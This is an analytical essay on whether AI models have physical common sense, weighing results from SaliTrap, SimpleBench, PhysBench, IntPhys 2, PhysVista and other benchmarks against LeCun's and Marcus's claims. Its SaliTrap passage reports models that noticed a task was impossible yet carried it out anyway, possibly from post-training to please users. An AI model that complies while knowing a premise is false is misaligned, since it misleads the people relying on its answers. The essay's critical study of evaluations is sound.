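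Claude Opus 4.7 did best on SaliTrap, with 54.8% right, followed by GPT-5.5 with 45.5%. MiniMax-M2.7 came last with 8.8%. These scores don't measure how often models make such mistakes in ordinary use, because the researchers kept rewriting the questions until a strong model failed on them. Every task in SaliTrap is impossible, so a model that objected to all of them with a plausible explanation would score very well.

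Some of the wrong answers came from models that had recognised the problem. GPT-5.5 missed it altogether in about 32% of cases, but in another 22% it recognised the problem and still carried out the task. GLM-5.1 recognised the problem and carried out the task anyway in 44% of cases. A model that mentions the holes in a spoon and then works out how many trips the user will need doesn't lack knowledge about spoons. It may have learned in post-training to give people what they ask for.

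Wu and colleagues conclude that the models have the necessary knowledge but that the misleading details suppress it. In support, they report that the models often answered correctly when asked about the same facts without the surrounding task. But they ran this test on cases where the model had already recognised the problem, so it isn't surprising that it had the knowledge. The conclusion is less secure for the answers that never mentioned a problem.

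*BrainBench* (2026), a collection of brainteasers, gives a similar diagnosis. Models averaged only 40% on its questions with an unstated physical requirement, such as that a car must be present to be repaired. *BrainBench* attributes this to a habit of recommending walking when a place is nearby, which is usually sensible. On this account, the models know that the car must be there but don't use that knowledge.

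### Results on broader tests

The car wash question became famous because models failed it, so it is a poor guide to how they do on everyday questions in general. SimpleBench is a broader test, with more than 200 multiple-choice questions about space and time, social situations and verbal tricks. The questions are text-only and have six possible answers each, so guessing would score about 17%. According to Epoch AI's *SimpleBench*, they were meant to be hard for the models of the time but fairly easy for people.

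SimpleBench's developers gave 25 questions each to nine people, who averaged 83.7%. The developers reported that the early model o1-preview scored 41.7%. Gemini 3 Pro Preview later reached 76.4%. The newsletter writer Mikhail Doroshenko recorded that by June 2026 Claude Fable led with 81.9%, followed by Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview with 79.6%.

SimpleBench's *Where Everyday Human Reasoning Still Surpasses Frontier Models* still describes people as better than every model tested, and Claude Fable as the best model. The leaderboard has since changed. Tabbit's *SimpleBench* (2026) gives these scores from 8 September 2026.

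| | Score |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 86.6% |
| GPT-6 Astra Pro | 86.5% |
| Nine people | 83.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 83.6% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 82.4% |

The differences among the top scores mean little. Nine people answered 25 questions each, so the human average rests on 225 answers and has a margin of error of about 5 points either way, or more if some of the nine were much better than others. The best models have caught up with people on this test, but these figures don't show that they do better.

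That is a large change from 41.7%, and it counts against any forecast that models would keep falling for trick questions that ordinary people get right. It is less direct evidence about everyday physics, because the total also includes social and verbal questions. SimpleBench also doesn't pair its questions with altered versions, so a model could get some of its points because it has learned to avoid the obvious answer.

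In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google (2026) counted how many easy questions a model gets right every time. They wrote 136 questions that are simple for people and three close variants of each, for a total of 544. They included a question only if at least one of five models had got it wrong at least once in four tries.

The five best of the 18 models tested answered between 96% and 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. When models had to be right consistently, across repeated tries and the variants, the average for those five fell to about 86%. Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*, reported that GPT-6.2 Astra did best, with 92.4%. The lowest score was below 20%.

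The fall from 97% to 86% doesn't reveal a separate weakness. If a model has a 97% chance of answering correctly each time, it will get four answers in a row right only

0.97⁴ ≈ 89%

of the time, even if its mistakes are scattered at random. The stricter score mostly shows what a 3% error rate amounts to for somebody who needs several right answers together. That matters to a company that wants to run a model unsupervised, and much less to anyone asking whether the model has the knowledge at all. The top five models solved every group of questions at least some of the time.

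*Humanity's First Exam* also contains little everyday physics. Only 4 of its 136 groups test common sense about the physical world, and errors in visual perception caused 73% of the wrong answers. The high scores show that leading models have become dependable on many easy questions, but they can't show whether the models still overlook the need to bring the car.

### Stacking blocks under another name

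In the Blocksworld puzzle, a model must plan how to rearrange stacks of blocks by moving one block at a time. PlanBench, a set of planning tests from Arizona State University, includes 600 Blocksworld problems in ordinary words and the same problems reworded. The reworded version replaces "pick up" with "attack" and "stack" with "overcome", but keeps the rules connecting the actions the same. A program that only followed the rules would do equally well on both versions.

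In 2024 the university's Karthik Valmeekam, Kaya Stechly and Subbarao Kambhampati reported that GPT-4 solved about a third of the problems in ordinary words and almost none when the words were disguised. OpenAI's reasoning model o1-preview solved about 98% of the ordinary versions and 53% of the disguised ones. GPT-4 evidently relied heavily on the familiar words. They helped o1-preview too, but it could solve many problems without them. Both models are old, and their scores are weak evidence of what current models can do.

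Blocksworld tests planning under given rules, not physics. Its blocks never slip or topple, and the problem includes every rule that matters. When the problem uses ordinary words, a model can draw on what it knows about real stacks, such as the need to clear away whatever is on top. The disguised version removes that help, so a low score on it doesn't show that a model is confused about blocks. Most people would also find the planning harder if the moves were described as attacks instead of as moving bricks.

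### Three ways to interpret the results

Some people take these results to mean that models understand everyday physics but sometimes fail to apply it. If so, a model that recommends walking should correct itself when asked where the car will be when the user arrives. It should also make fewer errors when given more time to think, and rewording a question in ways that don't affect people's answers should have little effect on the model's. Jo's results and the progress on SimpleBench fit this interpretation well.

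Others think that a model learns many shortcuts, each of which works for questions worded a certain way. If so, its errors should depend on a question's wording. It should fail when two shortcuts conflict, as "short distances are for walking" does with "cars go to car washes", and fixing one failure shouldn't fix similar ones. The distance experiment and the trouble with the tyre shop both fit this interpretation. But to respond correctly to a one-word change in dozens of new scenarios, a model would need a great many narrow shortcuts, and at some point it becomes hard to say how having them differs from understanding.

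The distance experiment is also weaker evidence for a patchwork than it seems. More than a quarter of Rapidata's respondents said they would walk to a car wash 50 metres away, and presumably far fewer would say so if it were 5 kilometres away. People's answers would then vary with distance too, but nobody would conclude that those respondents don't understand car washes. They answered too fast, using a rule that usually works, and *BrainBench* describes the models' mistakes in almost the same terms.

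A third view is that the question has no clear answer until both sides agree on a test. People who hold this view expect the argument to continue whatever models score, because defenders can call any failure a lapse and skeptics can call any success a shortcut. They make no prediction about what a model will get right. The argument has continued so far, though the two sides could address this by committing in advance to how they would interpret the results.

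A suitable test would ask models and people the same new pairs of questions several times, and follow every wrong answer with a question about the missing fact. For example, a car owner might need tyres or a calendar from a shop 50 metres or 5 kilometres away. If models have lapses, they should mostly make the mistakes that hurried people make, and correct them when asked about the car. If their knowledge is a patchwork, they should make some errors that people hardly ever make, and the follow-up question should often fail to help.

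## What happens when the physics must be seen and not read?

LeCun's claim about the pushed table was part of a wider claim that physical common sense comes from rich sensory input, like that which children and cats get by looking around. A model could correctly describe what happens to the mug on the table without refuting the wider claim. Tests with pictures and video bear on that claim, but they can't settle whether a model knows the physics in the text examples, because a model that misjudges a video of a rolling ball may still know how balls roll.

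A model can answer a question about a video incorrectly for at least two reasons. It may have misread the scene, for example by missing a hole in a wall, or it may have seen the hole but failed to work out that the ball would go through it. Most of the errors on *Humanity's First Exam* were visual, so a low score on a video test doesn't necessarily mean that the model reasons poorly about physics.

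### Ten thousand questions about pictures

*PhysBench* (Chow, Mao and colleagues, 2025) contains 10,002 multiple-choice questions about photographs, videos and simulations. Each question has four options, so guessing would score 25%. The researchers also helped GPT-4o by giving it programs that find objects, outline them and estimate their distance, and notes on physics, such as the fact that a shadow moves the opposite way from the light.

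| Type of question | Example | People | GPT-4o | GPT-4o with help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Properties | Which ball is more elastic? | 97% | 57% | 58% |
| Relationships | Which object is closest to the teacup? | 96% | 65% | 84% |
| Scene | How did the light or the camera move? | 95% | 30% | 45% |
| Events | Which can will the ball land in? | 96% | 47% | 51% |

GPT-4o averaged 49%, against 96% for people. The average understates its grasp of everyday physics, because its lowest score was on scene questions, some of which are about the camera's focal length. But it got fewer than half of the questions about events right.

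To find out why models failed, the researchers collected three models' explanations for their answers to 500 questions, and experts classified the mistakes. The experts attributed 37% of GPT-4o's errors to misperception, 34% to missing knowledge and 14% to faulty reasoning. These figures depend on the explanations, which may not match how the model reached its answers.

The experiment with added help is better evidence. The help raised the score on relationships by 19 points but the score on events by only 4, so most of the errors about events remained even when GPT-4o had better information about where things were. However, the added programs analyse single images, so GPT-4o could still have misjudged how fast things were moving, which would also be a failure of seeing.

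Wizwand's *Physical Perception on PhysBench*, a web page that collects results, listed GPT-5 at 64.4% in February 2026. That is 15 points above GPT-4o and more than 30 points below people. Peng, Lu and colleagues (2026) report in *PhysVista* that models can answer some PhysBench questions from the wording alone, so the real gap may be wider.

### Will the cone reach the mat?

Bagdonaviciute and Vineet (2025), in *Physics Knowledge in Frontier Models*, tried to separate seeing from predicting, using simulated videos from two collections, Physion and Physion++. In one scene, a cone rolls towards a wall. The cone rolls through to its goal if the wall has a hole and stops if the wall is solid.

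In the main version of the test, each video ended early and the model had to predict whether the object would reach the goal. The researchers also asked five simpler questions about each video. Three tested whether the model had identified the moving object, the goal and anything else that mattered, such as the hole. The other two tested whether it understood the motion and the spatial relations between the objects.

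If mistakes in perception caused the wrong predictions, a model should predict much better on videos where it had identified everything. The table shows how often two OpenAI models predicted correctly.

| | Passed all the seeing questions | Failed at least one | Passed both physics questions | Failed at least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 56.0% | 54.4% | 56.3% | 54.4% |
| o1 | 54.1% | 50.8% | 60.1% | 48.6% |

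Guessing on a yes-or-no question scores about 50%. If a model knows the answer for a share *k* of the videos and guesses on the rest, its accuracy is

*p* = *k* + (1 − *k*)/2, so *k* = 2*p* − 1

Even when GPT-4o had identified everything in a video, it was right only 56% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Failing to recognise the objects was therefore not its main problem.

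Bagdonaviciute and Vineet conclude that models often rely on superficial cues to get the right answer without understanding the scene. They present this as support for an old criticism, made by Marcus among others, that such systems match patterns instead of reasoning about causes. But with scores this close to 50%, many of the right answers may be lucky guesses, which don't depend on understanding the scene. The result for o1 is more informative. It scored 11.5 points higher on videos where it had passed both physics questions, so understanding the motion seemed to help. The study gives no human score, and the models it tested are old.

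### A ball that rolls through a brick

Psychologists study what infants know about objects by showing them impossible events and timing how long they look. *IntPhys 2* (Bordes, Garrido and colleagues, 2025), which came from Meta, where LeCun then worked, adapted this method to test AI models. One scene, in which a silver ball rolls down a path, has four videos. The ball either changes course or carries straight on, with or without a brick in the way. Changing course is possible only with the brick there, and carrying straight on is possible only without it, so a model can't do well just by favoring one kind of motion.

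The main set has 1,012 videos. Three people rated each one, and their majority verdict was right 96.4% of the time. GPT-4o scored 53.8% and Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 55.6%, while guessing would score 50%. Even these scores are inflated, because the researchers ran most models about a dozen times with different settings and reported the best result.

V-JEPA 2, a Meta model trained on video, scored highest, at 57.5%. It follows a design that LeCun recommends, in which the model predicts an abstract summary of what comes next instead of every pixel. On an older test with simpler scenes, an earlier V-JEPA model had scored 98% and Gemini 2.5 Flash 56%. This is good evidence for LeCun's view that video can teach physics that language models lack, although the researchers tested the two models differently. They questioned Gemini in words, but for V-JEPA they measured how far the video departed from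 the model's predictions.

The advantage nearly disappeared on the harder test, which counts against the view that video is what language models lack. *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data* (2025), an opinion paper that also uses IntPhys 2, argues that video may not be enough.

It is hard to say whether these models failed at seeing or at physics. Every scene hides an object for a while, so a model has to remember what it can no longer see. Gemini's software also took only one frame per second, so the researchers had to stretch the videos to give it enough frames. A model that received no frame of the ball meeting the brick could not judge what happened between them.

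Newer models have not done much better. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *PhysMRV*, tested four models with public parameters and got scores of 48% to 50%. The best result rose to 54% when they supplied descriptions of similar events and the relevant physical rules. One model called most events possible whatever it was shown. Wang and colleagues suggest that models have this bias because their training videos mostly show possible events. If so, a model might have learned that balls don't pass through bricks, and therefore conclude that the ball in the video can't have passed through one.

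A much higher score came from systems that nobody had trained on either video or physics. Internò, Pondaven and colleagues (2026), in *GEOPHYS*, used image encoders, which turn a still picture into a list of numbers. A video then becomes a path through a space of such numbers, and an impossible event tends to put a kink in it. If **v**_t is the step from one frame to the next, the angle θ_t between two successive steps is given by

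cos θ_t = (**v**_t · **v**_(t+1)) / (|**v**_t| |**v**_(t+1)|)

Internò and colleagues used this angle and similar measures from four encoders to identify the impossible video in 93.3% of the pairs in IntPhys 2. The human raters judged one video at a time, which is harder than choosing between two matched videos. Internò and colleagues call the link "purely statistical" and don't claim that the encoders reason about physics. A future language model could likewise score 93% without reasoning about physics.

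### Naming, measuring and predicting

PhysVista, from October 2026, has the most recent scores for leading models on a range of video tasks.

| Task | GPT-5.2 | GPT-6 Sol | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Describe the scene and where things are | 85% | 81% | 79% | 80% |
| Put shuffled frames in order | 41% | 83% | 52% | 91% |
| Explain what caused an event | 57% | 78% | 69% | 77% |
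| Predict what happens next | 48% | 47% | 48% | 59% |
| Predict what would happen if conditions changed | 34% | 45% | 37% | 50% |

The newer models are much better at explaining events they have watched, but GPT-6 Sol is no better than GPT-5.2 at predicting what comes next. This fits LeCun's complaint that language models can't predict consequences.

The prediction task has problems of its own, though. Some of its options differ only slightly, for example in whether an object stops just before a mark or exactly at it. AI generated some of the videos, and objects in those don't always obey the laws of physics. A model that correctly predicts what a real ball would do could be scored as wrong because the generated ball did something else. Peng and colleagues' main results include no human score, so they don't show how hard the questions are for people. The researchers also didn't test Claude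 Fable or Gemini 4.

Poor measurement may explain part of the difficulty. Both new models scored only 35% on estimating the relative sizes of objects, and a model that can't estimate sizes will have trouble predicting exactly where something stops.

*TriPhysBench* (Sun, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reported the same weakness in November. Its 410 questions require calculations about filmed events, such as the kinetic energy of a mechanic's moving hand. The model has to estimate the hand's speed *v* from the video, find a typical mass *m* for a hand and calculate ½*mv*². The best model, Gemini 3.6 Flash, answered 50.4% of the questions correctly. On the questions based on measurements from video, it scored 0.90 out of 1 for its formulas but only 0.49 for its observations. Errors in observation can grow in the calculation, since overestimating the speed by 40% roughly doubles the energy.

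Sometimes a model hardly seems to use the video. *QuantiPhy* (Li, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) tested models on more than 3,300 numerical questions about videos and found that the models relied more on remembered facts about the world than on what they were shown. Such a model might give a typical speed for a car even if the car in the video was moving very slowly.

These results suggest that current models are fairly good at naming what is in a scene and recalling the relevant physics, but bad at measuring. Gemini 3.6 Flash usually knows the formula but misjudges the ball, whereas people can catch a ball without knowing any formula. LeCun is right that the models lack something, but they do know that an object on a moving table moves with the table.

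*PhysBrain 1.5* (2026) tests whether more sensory data would help. Its developers took an 8-billion-parameter model that already accepted images and trained it further on data that included robot recordings and about 30,000 hours of video of people handling things. The model's average on 28 tests of spatial and practical understanding rose from 59.5 to 72.5, close to the 73.3 that GPT-6 Astra scored with little reasoning time. Part of the gain came from training on similar questions. The score on one test, MindCube, rose from 34 to 86 after training on MindCube examples, and that increase accounts for nearly 2 of the 13 points.

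The result supports LeCun's claim that sensory data helps. It counts against his view that developers need a different design, because PhysBrain 1.5 still works like a language model, predicting one small unit after another, with extra units for actions and images.

### What the sceptics say now

LeCun explained his current position in a 2026 conversation with Manyika and in an undated interview with Gamble about AMI Labs, in *AI for the Real World*. The table compares his and Marcus's current positions with what they said earlier.

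| | 2020–2023 | More recently | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeCun on particular facts | A text-trained machine will never learn that an object moves with the table | Models fail on versions of a question that they weren't trained for | Narrower |
| LeCun on text | A system trained on language alone will never approximate human intelligence | Training on text alone will never produce human-level AI | The same |
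| LeCun on design | Text lacks the necessary information | Predicting every detail of a video doesn't work well either | New, compared with the table claim |
| LeCun on animals | Cats know this physics without language | AI doesn't come close to animals in understanding the physical world | Stronger |
| Marcus | Language models are "inherently weak" at understanding the physical world unless combined with symbolic systems | More training data alone won't solve hallucinations and reasoning | Narrower |

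LeCun hasn't become more cautious in general. He told Gamble that language models work well for coding and mathematics, where manipulating symbols is much of the reasoning, but that for everyday common sense and planning "they're just never going to get there". He also called them "completely incapable" of predicting the consequences of their actions. Claude Opus 5.5's 59% on PhysVista's prediction task is poor but hard to reconcile with complete incapacity. LeCun could fairly reply that picking an outcome from a list is easier than planning an action.

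His argument from the amount of data has become much weaker. He now assumes that the optic nerves carry a tenth as much data as in his 2024 estimate, and by his own account a four-year-old has taken in roughly as much data as a modern language model gets from text. The argument therefore depends on visual data being more useful than text.

The objection to predicting every detail matters because many leading models now train on images as well as text. LeCun told Manyika that developers had tried cutting video into small squares and treating them like words, and that "it doesn't work that well". His reason is that nobody can predict every pixel. If you let go of a pen balanced on your hand, you know it will fall but not in which direction. He thinks a model should learn to ignore what it can't predict.

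The comparison with animals is the hardest to test because a cat can't answer PhysBench questions and a chatbot can't attempt physical tasks such as jumping onto a shelf. LeCun's own example of learning physics is of infants at about eight months, who throw toys from a high chair and watch them fall. Tests based on surprise would be fairer because they need no words, but none of the studies above included an animal.

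Marcus's 2025 summary of his old claim covers only the scaling up of training data and doesn't mention the physical world. A model that learned everyday physics through post-training, or with the help of other software, wouldn't contradict that summary, but it could well have contradicted his 2022 statement that language models needed symbolic systems. He was already demanding explicit models of the world in 2020, so that demand isn't a response to later successes.

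### Have the goalposts moved?

People who accuse LeCun of moving the goalposts can point out that he first said language models would never get the table example right, then came to expect right answers and attributed them to memory. He now wants machines that can plan, predict the results of their actions and understand the world as well as an animal does, and he again says language models will never do this. Anyone who built such a model might reasonably expect him to ask for something else.

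LeCun's defenders can reply that the table was only an illustration, and the dates support them. He was already recommending video in the interview where he brought up the table. He published the design behind V-JEPA in 2022, and he and Browning made their broad claim about language that August. All of this came before GPT-4. Marcus had also said that his examples stood for a general weakness, and he gave Aaronson his harder test, about novels and films, in 2022. Neither man added his harder requirements after models had solved the easy examples.

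The defence works for the wider claims, but it doesn't make the examples irrelevant. If a failure would have been evidence for a claim, a success has to be evidence against it. Let *C* be the claim that text can't teach physical common sense. Before anyone tests the example, the probabilities must satisfy

P(*C*) = P(fail) × P(*C* | fail) + P(pass) × P(*C* | pass)

Suppose a critic is 70% confident in *C* and 90% sure that the model will fail, and that a failure would raise his confidence to 75%. Then a pass should lower it to

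(0.70 − 0.90 × 0.75) / 0.10 = 25%

LeCun said "never", so he was about as sure of failure as anyone can be, and a success should change his mind a lot. It should change his mind less if he can show that the models merely memorised the answer. He can also say that the table example was never evidence for his wider claim, but then it gave his listeners no reason to believe that claim in 2022.
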